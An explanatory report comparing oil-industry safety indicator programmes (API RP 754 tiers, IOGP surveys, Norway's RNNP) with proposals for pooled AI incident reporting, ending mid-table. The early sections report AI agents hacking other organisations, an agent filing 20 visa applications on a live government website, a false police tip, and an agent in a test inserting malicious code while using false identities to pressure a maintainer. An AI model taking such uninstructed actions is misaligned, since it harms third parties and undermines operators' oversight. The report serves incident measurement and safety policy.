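# Collecting and Comparing Safety Indicators Across AI Developers

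## What a shared safety indicator programme is

A shared safety indicator programme is an arrangement in which companies in a hazardous industry agree which failures and safeguards to count, count them in the same way, and send the numbers to a common collector. The collector calculates a figure for the whole industry and lets each company see how it compares. Oil refiners, oil producers and offshore regulators have run such programmes for years. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, mostly decide for themselves what to report.

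During the year OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all disclosed that their AI agents (models that act on a computer with little human supervision) had hacked other organisations (*Singapore proposes AI incident reporting pilot to boost AI safety*, The Straits Times). The disclosures followed no common format or timetable. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that an agent had breached the country's Medicare statistics portal, and then wrote to a general public inbox. Google took nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. Anthropic searched its own test transcripts, published what it found in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*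 (2026), and encouraged other laboratories to search theirs.

Outsiders have tried to count these incidents. *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*, published by IT Brew, reports that the AI security company Manifold Security had 59 public incidents in its ledger on 30 October, all from between July 2025 and September 2026. ITWeb's *Rogue AI agents spark calls for jail time* reports that the Vienna Agentic Incidents Database has 30 since 2022. In September, *AI* (Parekh, 2026) cited an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of episodes. These figures measure different things, because the compilers had different material and different criteria for what to include. The counts also leave out how much agent activity produced the events. So nobody can say which developer does better, or whether agents cross their limits more often than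 they did a year ago or merely run more and get more scrutiny.

### The vocabulary, on one storage tank

A refinery tank that operators fill with petrol can illustrate most of the terms. An alarm sounds when the level gets too high, an automatic valve then shuts off the flow, and a wall around the tank holds any petrol that still spills.

The alarm, the valve and the wall are **barriers**, technical or organisational safeguards that stop an event from becoming an accident. A rule that somebody must watch the gauge during filling is also a barrier. Safety engineers often picture barriers as slices of Swiss cheese, after a model the psychologist James Reason proposed in 1990. Every slice has holes, and harm gets through when the holes line up.

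A **safety indicator** is a number, defined in advance and counted the same way each time, that should show how well a hazard is controlled. One example is the number of times a year that petrol overflows a tank. The number of workers who slip on the stairs is also a safety statistic, but it doesn't show how well that hazard is controlled. The American Petroleum Institute (API) made this point in its testimony to the US Chemical Safety Board, *Process Safety Indicators for Major Accident Prevention* (2012), by citing the Baker panel, which examined BP's American refineries after the Texas City explosion of 2005. The panel found that excellent figures for personal injuries give no indication of how well a plant keeps dangerous material inside its pipes.

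Spills per year is a **lagging indicator**, because it counts failures that have already happened. The share of shut-off valves that fail when a technician tests them is a **leading indicator**, because it measures the state of the safeguards before a failure. Where accidents are rare, lagging indicators are weak evidence of safety, since five years without a spill may be due to good valves or good luck. But the two kinds overlap. If the alarm fails and the valve still closes in time, the event is a lagging indicator for the alarm and a leading indicator for spills. API quoted the sociologist Andrew Hopkins, who thought the label "ultimately of little consequence" as long as the indicator measures whether the controls work.

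A **near miss** is an event that caused no serious harm but could have under slightly different conditions, such as a tank filling past its alarm and stopping a few centimetres short of the rim. How slight the difference must be is a matter of judgement, so two sites with identical years may log different numbers of near misses. A **precursor event** is an event of a defined type that can develop into a major accident if the remaining safeguards fail, such as a gas leak above a set rate. Recording one takes less judgement, because the leak counts whether or not anyone on site thought it was a close call. API's process safety standard, RP 754, sorts its indicators into four tiers. The tier for challenges to safety systems covers similar events, such as the breach of a safe operating limit.

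A raw count favours small companies, so collectors divide it by an **exposure measure**, the amount of activity behind it. Refiners use hours worked. API defines the rate of process safety events, which are unplanned or uncontrolled releases that do harm or exceed a threshold quantity, as

rate = number of events × 200,000 ÷ total workforce hours

The 200,000 hours represent 100 workers over a year. Suppose one refinery has three releases in 2,000,000 hours worked and another has two in 800,000. Their rates are 0.3 and 0.5 releases per 200,000 hours, so the second refinery has the worse record despite having fewer releases.

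**Coverage** is the share of the industry that supplies data. It can be measured by company or by activity, and the choice matters. For 2011, according to API, 32 companies with 92% of US refining capacity reported to the American Fuel and Petrochemical Manufacturers, another trade association, while 21 companies with 91% of capacity reported to API itself. The first group had 11 more companies but only one percentage point more of capacity. **Benchmarking** is what the manager of the second refinery does when she compares her 0.5 with the other plant's 0.3 or with an industry average. AI researchers use "benchmark" differently, to mean a set of test problems that they give to models.

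US agencies have started to write AI versions of some of these terms. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines a **control incident** as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator set on the task, or the operator's means of oversight. ("Super intelligence" here means AI. An executive order has federal agencies use the term, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.) The agencies also define a control near-miss, which National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes as an event that stopped short of a control incident that was imminent or reasonably foreseeable.

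*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a clear case involving one of Anthropic's models. The model's task was to fill out a practice copy of a government form. When the copy would not load, the model went to the live State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications. No outsider had hacked or tricked the model. Most cases will be less clear, and a developer has to decide which uninstructed actions are "significant", much as the refinery has to decide which full tanks were close calls.

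### Trend, comparison and lessons

People want three different things from pooled safety data, and the data that serve one purpose can be useless for another.

Regulators and the public mostly want to know whether the industry is getting safer. The indicators can show this only if the definitions stay the same and the same companies keep reporting. If the collector halves the minimum size of spill that counts, the total jumps even though actual spills haven't changed. If the refiner with the worst record stops reporting, the average improves even if the others are no safer.

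Counting incidents is also harder in AI because developers find many of them only by going back to look. Anthropic's first three cases came from a scan of roughly 141,000 transcripts, according to SecurityWeek. The scan missed a separate batch, which the company found in August while gathering material for METR, an independent organisation investigating the incidents. That batch contained a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic's count therefore rose by a third because of a search, although no new incident had occurred.

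Dates cause trouble for the same reason. Hoefer recounts that another Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July, and that the company detected it in late September and told the department in early October. This incident falls in the third quarter if charted by date of event, but in the fourth if charted by date of notice. Charting by date of event also always makes the latest months look too good, because some of their incidents have yet to be disclosed. In Manifold's ledger, the median time between an incident's first action and its disclosure is 70 days. If that delay holds, a chart drawn today would be missing about half of the incidents from ten weeks ago that will eventually be disclosed.

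Companies want to compare their safety with that of other developers. In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI complains that it has to make consequential safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories work to comparable standards. Its example is its pause in training and evaluation in September, which put it at a competitive disadvantage. Fair comparison requires stable definitions and a measure of exposure that grows in proportion to the opportunities for failure. Even in refining, hours worked is only a rough measure of exposure, because a highly automated plant can process the same amount of oil with fewer people and will then show a higher rate for the same number of leaks.

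AI agents have no settled exposure measure, and the choice can greatly change an incident rate. Anthropic's first scan, in the summer, found three incidents in 141,000 transcripts, or one in 47,000. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* reports that in July the UK AI Security Institute found unauthorised real-world activity in 10 of 122 test runs, or about one in 12. Anthropic counted break-ins at real organisations per transcript, while the institute counted any unauthorised real-world action per test run. The institute had also deliberately given its agents internet access and disabled some of the safeguards. The two rates therefore don't show that the institute's agents were thousands of times more dangerous.

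The indicators that give a site the most warning are also the hardest to compare across companies. API standardised its definitions only for actual releases. It left the leading indicators, which measure safety-system challenges and daily operating discipline, largely to each company because it judged that plants differ too much in their hazards and barriers.

Engineers want **lessons**, and a number is almost useless for that purpose. A refinery gains a lot from learning that a certain valve sticks in cold weather at a neighbouring plant, and nothing from learning only that the plant had three spills. Engineers need an account of what happened, in what order, and which barrier held or failed. They can do without full coverage or an exposure measure, because one well-described event at one company may be enough.

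Aviation is the usual model for a shared safety indicator programme. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, drew on this model on 28 October when he proposed a small international pilot for reporting AI incidents. Participants would first agree on common incident categories and on what information to share. The Straits Times reported that he also wanted the pilot to cover near misses, because cases that nobody is currently required to report can still hold lessons. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief by Zaheed Kara, likewise recommends that mandatory reporting cover near misses, and it also recommends independent investigations of the more serious events.

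The public record of 2026 is also thin on this point. According to IT Brew, companies fully disclosed the root cause in 24% of the incidents in Manifold's ledger, and the exact model and version in only 12%. Other laboratories would therefore often lack the information they need to start checking whether their own agents could fail in the same way.

The three purposes also require different levels of secrecy. A collector can add up counts and publish the total without identifying anyone, but a good narrative is hard to anonymise. Hoefer observes that a candid account of what failed and what engineers knew is as valuable to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent a repeat. A programme meant to produce both trends and lessons will probably need two forms, with different rules about who can read them.

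### Indicators, incident reports and model tests

Much of the current debate is about incident reporting, which overlaps with indicator collection but works differently. A company files an incident report after an event, to describe that event. In an indicator programme, every company files a return for every reporting period, giving its exposure as well as its count, even if that count is zero.

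That zero is useful because an authority that receives only incident reports cannot tell why a developer has filed none. The developer may have had no incident, failed to notice one, or judged it too minor to report. GovAI notes that, according to California officials, even the July breach of Hugging Face, a repository of AI software, by OpenAI's agents did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. A count of incident reports can serve as an indicator only if the threshold is fixed, the collector knows who was supposed to report, and there is a denominator for calculating a rate.

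A model test is an experiment in which the tester chooses the model, the task and the conditions, which may be harsher than anything in ordinary use. For this reason, Eurasia Review warns against reading the UK institute's 10 in 122 as a failure rate for commercial AI. Tests can reveal dangers that have not yet appeared in the field, which a count of past events cannot do, but they do not measure how often those dangers occur in practice.

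The same episode can be part of a test, an incident report and an indicator. In one of the institute's test runs, an agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and used false identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused. This was an incident, and the institute reported it. If developers and evaluators all counted such runs by the same rule, this run would also be included in an indicator.

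Some tests produce indicators directly. Technicians at the refinery repeat the valve check in the same way on valves in service, so the share of failures gives some indication of the plant's condition. An AI developer could similarly stage forbidden actions by an agent at regular intervals and record how many its monitoring misses.

A safety indicator has to track how well a developer controls its models, so not every number that a developer publishes regularly qualifies. For example, OpenAI has decided to publish the progress of its models' perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as a step towards a shared measure of AI progress. It is a welcome sign that a company will release a competitively sensitive figure for this purpose, but perplexity tracks how capable the models are, so it is not a safety indicator.

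### Who might collect

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the **Frontier Model Forum** in 2023 as a non-profit industry body for work on the safety of the most capable models. Its members have agreed to share certain safety information. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning a new body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). They hope to launch it by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

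The **UK AI Security Institute** is a government body that tests advanced models and publishes some of its findings, including the July incident. In November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham offered its expertise for international work on AI risk, Libnanews reported in *International security of the AI*.

Its American counterpart, long known as **CAISI**, is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of their models, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. It belongs to the Commerce Department, though in October the White House was planning to move three of its senior officials to the White House, according to a report that CNA relayed in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*.

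## The refinery and oil producers' surveys run by API and IOGP

### From Texas City to RP 754

On 23 March 2005, operators restarting a unit at BP's refinery in Texas City overfilled a distillation tower with flammable liquid. Relief valves opened and released the hot liquid into a drum whose stack was open to the air. The drum overflowed, and the escaping liquid ignited. The explosions and fire killed 15 people and injured 180.

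According to the US Chemical Safety Board's *Recommendation Status Change Summary* (2022), BP and the wider industry typically tracked workplace accidents such as slips, trips and falls rather than process safety. BP had some data that could have served as process safety indicators but did not use it systematically. The industry had no standard process safety indicators, and companies published almost nothing about their process safety, either company-wide or by site.

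In March 2007 the board asked API and the United Steelworkers, the main union in the oil industry, to write a national standard together. The board wanted the standard to include leading and lagging indicators, some for nationwide public reporting and some for use inside individual plants. It wanted the drafting committee to include members from industry, labour, government, science, and public interest and environmental groups. API started work in May 2008 and published RP 754 in April 2010, five years after the explosion.

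The board got the indicators it had recommended, but the committee that drafted them was less broad than the board had wanted. In 2012, API told the board that academics, government and labour organisations had taken part in the drafting. When the board reviewed the third edition in October 2022, it found that API had invited a broad range of participants but that the committee had no regulators, community leaders or environmental groups. The two accounts conflict on government's role, perhaps because they concern different editions. The board still accepted the standard because the drafting had followed the national rules on openness, balance and consensus. It closed its recommendation to API as an "acceptable alternative action" and judged the union's response separately.

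### The four tiers

**Tier 1** is for the most serious releases. API's *Guide to Reporting Process Safety Events* (2022) defines a Tier 1 event as a process safety event with at least one of these consequences:

- A worker dies or misses a day of work through injury.
- Somebody from outside the company dies or goes into hospital.
- Officials tell the community to evacuate or take shelter.
- A fire or explosion does at least $100,000 of direct damage.
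- The amount released within an hour reaches a threshold for that material.

A separate rule covers relief valves and permitted chimneys because they are designed to release material. Their discharges count only if they reach the threshold and also create a danger or disruption, such as liquid raining down or a road closure.

**Tier 2** covers less serious releases. A release qualifies if it causes an injury that needs more than first aid or at least $2,500 of fire damage, or if the amount released reaches a threshold, which is lower than for Tier 1. For most crude oil, the outdoor threshold is 1,000 kg (about seven barrels) for Tier 1 and 100 kg for Tier 2. Indoor thresholds are lower because vapour collects and people have fewer ways out. A pump that leaks 150 kg of crude in an hour is a Tier 2 event outdoors and a Tier 1 event indoors. For the most toxic gases, the outdoor Tier 1 threshold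 is 5 kg. Steam has no threshold, so a steam leak counts only if it does harm.

A release counts once the material leaves the equipment meant to hold it. If petrol overflows a tank, the refinery has to count the spill even if the surrounding wall catches all of it.

**Tier 3** covers challenges to the safety systems that stop short of a Tier 1 or Tier 2 event. Examples are a tank filled past its safe limit, the activation of an emergency shutdown, a pipe inspection result outside the accepted range, and a leak too small for Tier 2. **Tier 4** measures the daily work that keeps safety barriers working, such as the share of safety training and of maintenance checks on critical equipment that staff complete on time.

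RP 754 requires companies to use indicators from all four tiers, but API collects only the first two for comparison, because only those have standard definitions. Suppose two refineries have identical tanks, and one sets its safe limit at 80% full and the other at 95%. The more cautious refinery will record more Tier 3 breaches. If API published those counts by company, that refinery would look worse and have a reason to raise its limit.

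Every year, each refinery site must report its results in all four tiers to its employees and their representatives. It must also make a summary of Tiers 1 and 2 available to the local community and emergency officials, and may add Tiers 3 and 4.

Even the standardised tiers leave companies some choice. They may classify materials by either of two systems, which API describes as "substantially, but not exactly, equivalent", as long as they keep to the same one. Some companies don't estimate small fire damage and instead assume that anything needing repair cost $2,500. API supplies a flowchart and 16 tables of worked examples to keep such judgements consistent. It treated 2010 as a trial year, found unclear points in the first returns, and had posted at least 25 clarifications on its website by mid-2012.

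### From the plant to the published rate

In the annual survey, the company responsible for running a plant safely reports the plant's events, even if another firm owns the site. It leaves out events on pipelines beyond its control and on ships and lorries not connected to the plant, as well as office fires, laboratory accidents and routine permitted emissions.

The company then adds up the hours that employees and contractors worked, excluding hours spent on major construction, because a big building project could add thousands of workers and lower the rate without making the plant safer. API also considered dividing by the amount of oil processed or by an engineering index of fire and explosion hazard. It chose hours as the best balance between availability of data, relevance to harm, and applicability to different kinds of plant.

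For each event, the company fills out a form with these fields:

- the site, date and time
- the consequences, including the number of injuries and deaths
- the category of material, and whether the release was indoors or outdoors
- the type of process, and what the plant was doing at the time (starting up, say, or in steady operation)
- the exact point of release, down to a gasket or a loose bolt
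- one to three causes from a fixed list of 12 groups, with a space for others
- a brief description of what happened and why

Tier 1 events also get **severity points**. Without them, Texas City would have been one event, the same as a seven-barrel spill of crude. API awards 1, 3, 9 or 27 points in each of five categories: human health, fire damage, amount released, effect on the community, and environmental harm off site. It then adds them up. A fire that kills one worker and does $2 million of damage scores 9 + 3 = 12, while any accident that kills several workers scores at least 27. API insists that the points are not a ranking and that an event with more points is not necessarily "worse", which limits what anyone can do with them. Its public table of results leaves them out. (Norway's national risk level project also weights precursor events by severity.)

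Companies send API the previous year's data in the first quarter. The American Fuel and Petrochemical Manufacturers (AFPM) runs a parallel survey and offers a data collection spreadsheet, both based on the same standard. Companies can upload their data to AFPM's online portal or submit an Excel file. Each company has to appoint an administrator, who decides which employees have access and reviews all data before submission. The deadline for 2023 data was 1 March 2024.

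The returns identify the company and the site, so the collectors could compare individual refineries. API's guide doesn't specify who may see the site-level data, and a trade association can't offer the statutory confidentiality that protects some reports from US offshore waters. AFPM gives its annual report to the companies that take part, and both API and AFPM publish totals.

In 2012, API expected to publish industry totals for that year's data, company results without names for 2013, and named results for 2014. Ten years later its guide promised only aggregate data, and its public figures for 2025 name no company. RP 754 requires companies to report Tiers 1 and 2 publicly every year, but they may do so through a trade association. The public can now follow the industry's trend, which it could not do before Texas City, but it still can't learn from API which companies have the most releases.

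### The refinery figures, 2011 to 2025

In 2025, 26 companies, with 92 refineries and 94% of US refining capacity, reported 77 Tier 1 events to API. The rate was 0.0574 per 200,000 hours worked, or one event in about 17 years for every 100 full-time workers. The table below shows the full series. The Tier 1 average pools the year shown and the four before it. For years before 2015, it pools all the years available.

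| Year | Refineries | Share of capacity | Tier 1 events | Tier 1 rate | Tier 1 average | Tier 2 events | Tier 2 rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 75 | 80% | 165 | 0.1232 | – | 359 | 0.2681 |
| 2012 | 78 | 81% | 106 | 0.0749 | 0.0984 | 315 | 0.2226 |
| 2013 | 80 | 84% | 100 | 0.0711 | 0.0892 | 315 | 0.2240 |
| 2014 | 85 | 87% | 118 | 0.0782 | 0.0862 | 319 | 0.2114 |
| 2015 | 95 | 90% | 147 | 0.0952 | 0.0882 | 290 | 0.1878 |
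| 2016 | 96 | 89% | 84 | 0.0548 | 0.0749 | 260 | 0.1695 |
| 2017 | 92 | 85% | 101 | 0.0716 | 0.0743 | 253 | 0.1794 |
| 2018 | 100 | 95% | 91 | 0.0560 | 0.0710 | 281 | 0.1728 |
| 2019 | 99 | 93% | 102 | 0.0608 | 0.0674 | 264 | 0.1574 |
| 2020 | 101 | 93% | 85 | 0.0612 | 0.0606 | 182 | 0.1311 |
| 2021 | 96 | 94% | 96 | 0.0770 | 0.0646 | 219 | 0.1756 |
| 2022 | 95 | 93% | 92 | 0.0682 | 0.0639 | 233 | 0.1728 |
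| 2023 | 96 | 95% | 85 | 0.0604 | 0.0651 | 211 | 0.1500 |
| 2024 | 94 | 95% | 90 | 0.0654 | 0.0662 | 234 | 0.1699 |
| 2025 | 92 | 94% | 77 | 0.0574 | 0.0655 | 182 | 0.1356 |

API's table lists the 2011 Tier 2 rate as 0.2861, but its chart shows 0.2681. The event counts and hours also give 0.2681, so the table probably has two digits swapped.

API states that the rolling average for Tier 1 has fallen by 33% since 2012 and has levelled off in recent years. The 33% is calculated correctly, but its starting point makes the fall look larger. The "2012" average, 0.0984, covers only 2011 and 2012, and 2011 had by far the highest rate in the series. Measured from the rate for 2012 alone (0.0749), the fall is about 13%. The first five-year window without 2011, from 2012 to 2016, also averages 0.0749, so comparing two full windows gives 13% as well.

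But AFPM's parallel survey suggests that 13% is too low. It covered more refineries than API's in the early years, and its average for 2012 to 2016 was 0.0906. The two series have been nearly identical since 2019, and the fall from AFPM's early average to today's 0.0655 is 28%.

The likely reason is that the refineries missing from API's early figures had higher event rates than the others. For 2011, AFPM counted 225 Tier 1 events at 105 refineries, while API's table has 165 at 75. If all 75 also reported to AFPM, the other 30 had 60 events in roughly 22 million hours, or about 0.55 per 200,000 hours, more than four times the rate of the 75. The 30 were smaller plants with fewer workers, but they also had more than twice as many events per unit of refining capacity as the 75.

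This calculation depends on an overlap that neither association confirms, and the two may have handled corrections differently. In 2012, API reported covering 82 refineries and 91% of capacity for 2011, but it has since revised those figures to 75 refineries and 80%. Even a survey that covers four-fifths of an industry can miss a large part of the problem. The same could happen in AI if the developers with the weakest controls stayed out.

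The Tier 1 event rate depends on hours worked as well as the number of events. Between 2019 and 2021, Tier 1 events fell from 102 to 96, but the rate rose by 27%. According to AFPM's records, this was because hours worked dropped from 335 million to 250 million over the pandemic, while the number of refineries hardly changed. The count alone suggests a slight improvement in safety, while the rate alone suggests a sharp decline. Neither is clearly right, because hours worked are only a rough measure of a refinery's exposure.

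### How much of the movement is chance

API warns that year-to-year changes "are not typically reliable indicators of underlying performance". AFPM gives a similar warning and adds that it applies especially to individual companies. Simple statistics support both warnings.

If events occur independently and at a steady average rate, their number in a year follows what statisticians call a Poisson distribution. When the average is λ events a year, the probability of exactly *k* events is

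P(k) = λᵏ e^(−λ) / k!

The typical deviation from the average, λ, is the square root of λ. For an industry that averages 81 events a year, that is 9, so a year with ten events more or fewer than average is not unusual.

A count of 77 is compatible with a true average anywhere from about 61 to 96, at the 95% confidence level. The 90 events in 2024 are within that range, so the 12% fall in the Tier 1 rate from 2024 to 2025 is not, on its own, evidence that refineries became safer.

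From 2016 to 2025, the annual number of Tier 1 events stayed between 77 and 102. After allowing for hours worked, that is about as much variation as the formula predicts for an industry whose safety never changed. The counts could have varied more than the formula predicts because events are not fully independent. For example, one hard freeze can burst pipes at several plants.

Chance would almost never produce a drop like the one from 147 events in 2015 to 84 in 2016. AFPM's figure fell too, from 164 to 102, so a change in who reported to API can't explain the drop. Either refineries had fewer serious releases or companies began to classify them differently, and we can't tell which from the counts alone.

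The same method gives a margin of error for the long-run trend. In API's data, Tier 1 fell by 13% between 2012–2016 and 2021–2025, with a range of 1% to 23%. Tier 2 fell by 21%, with a range of 14% to 27%. The Tier 2 trend is more certain because there are more Tier 2 events. Neither trend proves that the survey made refineries safer, because there was no comparable group of refineries without a survey.

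The 77 events in 2025 average about three per company, so a single company's count can vary widely by chance. A company with a true average of three will have between zero and seven events in 99% of years. It has about a 20% chance of recording one or none, and an 18% chance of recording five or more. If 26 equally safe companies all had a true average of three, in a typical year one would report none and two would report six or more. A newspaper could easily present these chance differences as a ranking of the best and worst refiners in America.

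Real improvement is just as hard to detect. If a company cut its true average from 3 events a year to 1.5, it would need nearly eight years of data on each side of the change to distinguish the difference from chance. If it also counted Tier 2 events, it would have about ten events a year in total and would need only a little over two years on each side. But most of those events are less serious, so using them assumes that small releases and disasters have similar causes.

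A year without a Tier 1 event is weak evidence that a refinery is safer than others. Refineries average 0.84 such events a year, so even if all were equally safe, about 43% would record none.

These figures come from an industry with 26 reporting companies and more than a decade of data, and there are far fewer frontier AI developers. If a survey of those developers counted only serious accidents, it would take many years to show a usable trend, so it would also need to include more common events.

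### The oil producers' version

The International Association of Oil and Gas Producers (IOGP) surveys the companies that find and extract oil and gas. It has collected safety data from its members worldwide since 1985, according to the general volume of its *Safety performance indicators* (2026). Participation is voluntary. IOGP's process safety figures go back to 2011 and use API's definitions of Tiers 1 and 2, with some guidance for wells. Like API, IOGP leaves Tiers 3 and 4 to the companies.

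IOGP's checks on the data companies submit are more visible than API's (IOGP, 2025). Each company gets a user guide with the definitions and fills out a questionnaire on how well its data fit them. Software runs a first check, then the secretariat (IOGP's permanent staff) and a working group of specialists review the submissions. Only the secretariat deals with the companies, and it replaces their names with codes before the working group sees the data, so that members don't learn which leaks happened at which rival. If a figure looks wrong and the company can't confirm it, the secretariat may exclude it.

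IOGP also leaves a company's events out of its rate when the company doesn't supply the drilling and production hours needed to calculate it. In 2024 this removed 87 of the 725 Tier 2 events. IOGP lists sabotage separately, which in 2023 kept 22 Tier 1 events out of a total of 218.

IOGP could not include three fatal Tier 1 events from 2024 in its main count because they occurred at companies that took part in its general safety survey but not its process safety survey. It did publish descriptions of the events. When each part of a survey is voluntary, the count may omit some of the worst events, even ones the collector knows about.

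IOGP counted 188 Tier 1 events in 2024, or 0.08 per million hours worked. API's refinery rate for the same year, converted to the same unit, was 0.33. API suggests that rates based on hours allow comparisons between sectors, but this gap probably doesn't mean that refineries are four times as dangerous as oil fields. An hour on a drilling crew and an hour in a refinery control room involve different equipment and different opportunities for a leak.

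From 2022 to 2024 the number of Tier 1 events hardly changed (182 and 188), but the rate fell by a third, from 0.12 to 0.08, because reported hours rose by 48%. The number of companies went only from 47 to 48. The fall is too big to be chance, but it could come from a change in the mix of companies. IOGP also applied a new edition of its definitions from 2023. An outsider can't recalculate the trend for a fixed group of companies, because the published rates don't identify the companies. The process safety volume of IOGP's *Safety performance indicators* (2026) warns that the data are "not necessarily representative" of the whole industry.

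That volume has the data for 2025. *Monthly Reflections July 2026*, by IOGP's safety director (Frost, 2026), reports that the Tier 1 rate stayed flat and the Tier 2 rate rose. The worst event was a fire during maintenance work that killed four people and left four with permanent impairments. Six other process safety incidents killed one person each. *Monthly Reflections June 2026* (Frost, 2026) noted that there were as many Tier 1 events as in 2024 but fewer process safety deaths, and that the deaths "could easily" have been higher. Frost is right to give the lower death toll little weight, because the counts are so small.

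IOGP's figures for all kinds of accident show, as Texas City did, that deaths can rise while the injury rate falls. In 2025 the rate of recordable injuries fell by 6%, but 52 people died, up from 32 in 2024, and the fatal accident rate rose by 75%. Deaths had also risen in 2024, but the fatal accident rate fell that year because members reported 26% more hours (JPT, *Report Presents Complex Safety Picture as Fatalities Rise but Fatality Rate Dips*, 2025).

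IOGP publishes accounts of individual events, which API's public report does not include. The narrative volume of IOGP's *Safety performance indicators* (2026) is 136 pages long, and a free online database holds descriptions of events from earlier years, with their causes and corrective actions. The companies write these accounts and submit them separately from the counts. They don't supply one for every Tier 1 event, so readers can't match the accounts to the statistics.

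The companies also choose the causes from a list that IOGP provides. They chose inadequate maintenance, inspection or testing most often in six of the eight years from 2014 to 2021. In 2021 they chose it 50 times and "poor leadership/organizational culture" once. This is hard to reconcile with Frost's reading of major disasters, which repeatedly finds the same themes, including leadership that has to weigh process safety against production and cost. Most Tier 1 events may have simpler causes than disasters do, but managers who fill in the form may also find it easier to blame equipment than senior leadership.

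Frost wants earlier warnings, and IOGP is working with other organisations on leading indicators, which neither survey currently compares between companies. In 2026 IOGP is also asking its members for data on near misses that could have killed or permanently impaired somebody. These near misses will be far more common than deaths, and so better for statistics, but harder to count consistently.

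## Norway's national risk level project

Norway's Risk Level project, known by its Norwegian initials RNNP, covers every oil and gas installation on the Norwegian continental shelf. Onshore plants have had a separate report since 2006. The project has collected data on the state of companies' safeguards since 2002, and it also weights each precursor event by the number of deaths expected to result. The offshore safety regulator, now called the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority (Havtil), runs the project, and unions and employers monitor it.

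### The dispute behind it

Between 1970 and 1985 major accidents killed more than 170 people in Norway's offshore industry, 123 of them in the *Alexander Kielland* accident of 1980. In the late 1990s the industry went through a large restructuring, and the parties couldn't agree on what this was doing to safety. As Vinnem (2025), in *Risk Level project in Norwegian oil and gas*, recalls, unions and authorities thought that risk was rising and claimed that safety was as bad as in the 1970s. Company managers claimed that it had never been better. (Vinnem is an insider, who developed the project's method and edited its reports for the first decade.)

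The existing figures could not settle the argument. According to Havtil (2026), the most common ones counted injuries that caused people to miss work. Like BP's figures before Texas City, they did not measure the risk of a major accident. Major accidents themselves were too rare to show a trend.

Work on new indicators began in 1999 under the Safety Forum, a body of unions, employers and authorities meant to repair relations between them. The first report came out in 2001 with data for 1996 to 2000. The number of incidents rose over that period, so the unions had been right about the direction of the trend. Vinnem writes that all the parties quickly accepted the figures as objective facts.

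They might not have done so if the regulator had worked alone, since it had taken the unions' side in the dispute. But company representatives sat on the body that oversaw the work, which gave companies a reason to trust the regulator's numbers.

### Who owns it now

Vinnem calls the Safety Forum the "owner" of the reports and says it approves each new report and each change of method. Havtil describes a weaker role, in which the forum comments on the procedure and results and recommends further work, while the regulator is responsible for carrying out and developing the project. According to Havtil's *Behind the RNNP results*, the regulator's specialists check the data and a team draws the conclusions before the forum sees them. The difference would matter most if the forum rejected a report, but neither account mentions such a case.

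Two other groups take part. In one, specialists from companies and universities examine the data and propose conclusions. The other has members from all three parties and advises on what the project should measure next. Havtil lists 18 of its own staff and 19 people from the consultancy Safetec as having worked on the 2025 results, though probably few of them did so full time.

Companies supply some of the data, partly by law and partly voluntarily. The regulator takes the rest from its own incident and drilling databases, and it checks the two against each other. This is necessary even for injuries. In 2025 the regulator recorded 208 reportable injuries offshore but had not received the official form for 60% of them, including 12 of the 23 serious injuries. Vinnem considers it unlikely that serious injuries go unreported, because they are so severe. The final count may well be complete,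 but only because the regulator looked beyond the official forms.

### Weighting a leak by the deaths it could cause

The main indicator for major accidents uses ten types of precursor event, including gas and oil leaks, loss of control over a well, fires, structural damage and ships on a collision course. The regulator sets a reporting threshold for each type, low enough to get a usable number of events and high enough to exclude trivial ones. For leaks from process equipment, the threshold is 0.1 kg per second.

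A leak just over that threshold and a violent gas eruption from a well are both precursors, but they aren't equally dangerous. The indicator therefore gives each event a weight, which Havtil's *Metoderapport Utviklingstrekk 2025 norsk sokkel*, the project's methodology report, defines as the expected number of deaths once the event has occurred. In symbols:

indicator = (Σᵢ Σⱼ nᵢⱼ × vᵢⱼ) ÷ H

Here nᵢⱼ is the number of events of type *i* in a year on installations of type *j*, vᵢⱼ is the weight for that combination, and H is hours worked. The five types of installation are fixed platforms, floating production units, groups of platforms joined by bridges, normally unmanned platforms, and mobile rigs. The regulator scales the published result so that 2005 equals 100.

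Most of the weights come from 23 risk analyses of individual installations, made between 2010 and 2019. These analyses trace an event through the barriers that could stop it and assign each possible outcome a probability and a number of deaths. For a routine well incident on a fixed platform, the regulator estimates a 0.002 chance of a blowout (an uncontrolled flow from the well) and 0.75 expected deaths if one occurs. The weight is 0.002 × 0.75 = 0.0015, or one death for every 670 such incidents. For a severe eruption of shallow gas, the chance of a blowout is 0.75, so the weight is 0.56.

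Barriers outside the installation also affect the weight. A passing ship on course to hit a fixed platform gets a weight of 0.0081 if nobody monitors nearby traffic, and 0.0012 if a control centre does.

The following example uses invented counts for fixed platforms with 50 million working hours a year. The weights are close to the real ones: 0.002 for a small leak, 0.0015 for a routine well incident and 0.56 for a severe shallow-gas incident.

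| Year | Small leaks | Routine well incidents | Severe gas incidents | Total events | Expected deaths | Per 100 million hours | Three-year average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 20 | 0 | 30 | 0.050 | 0.10 | – |
| 2 | 10 | 20 | 0 | 30 | 0.050 | 0.10 | – |
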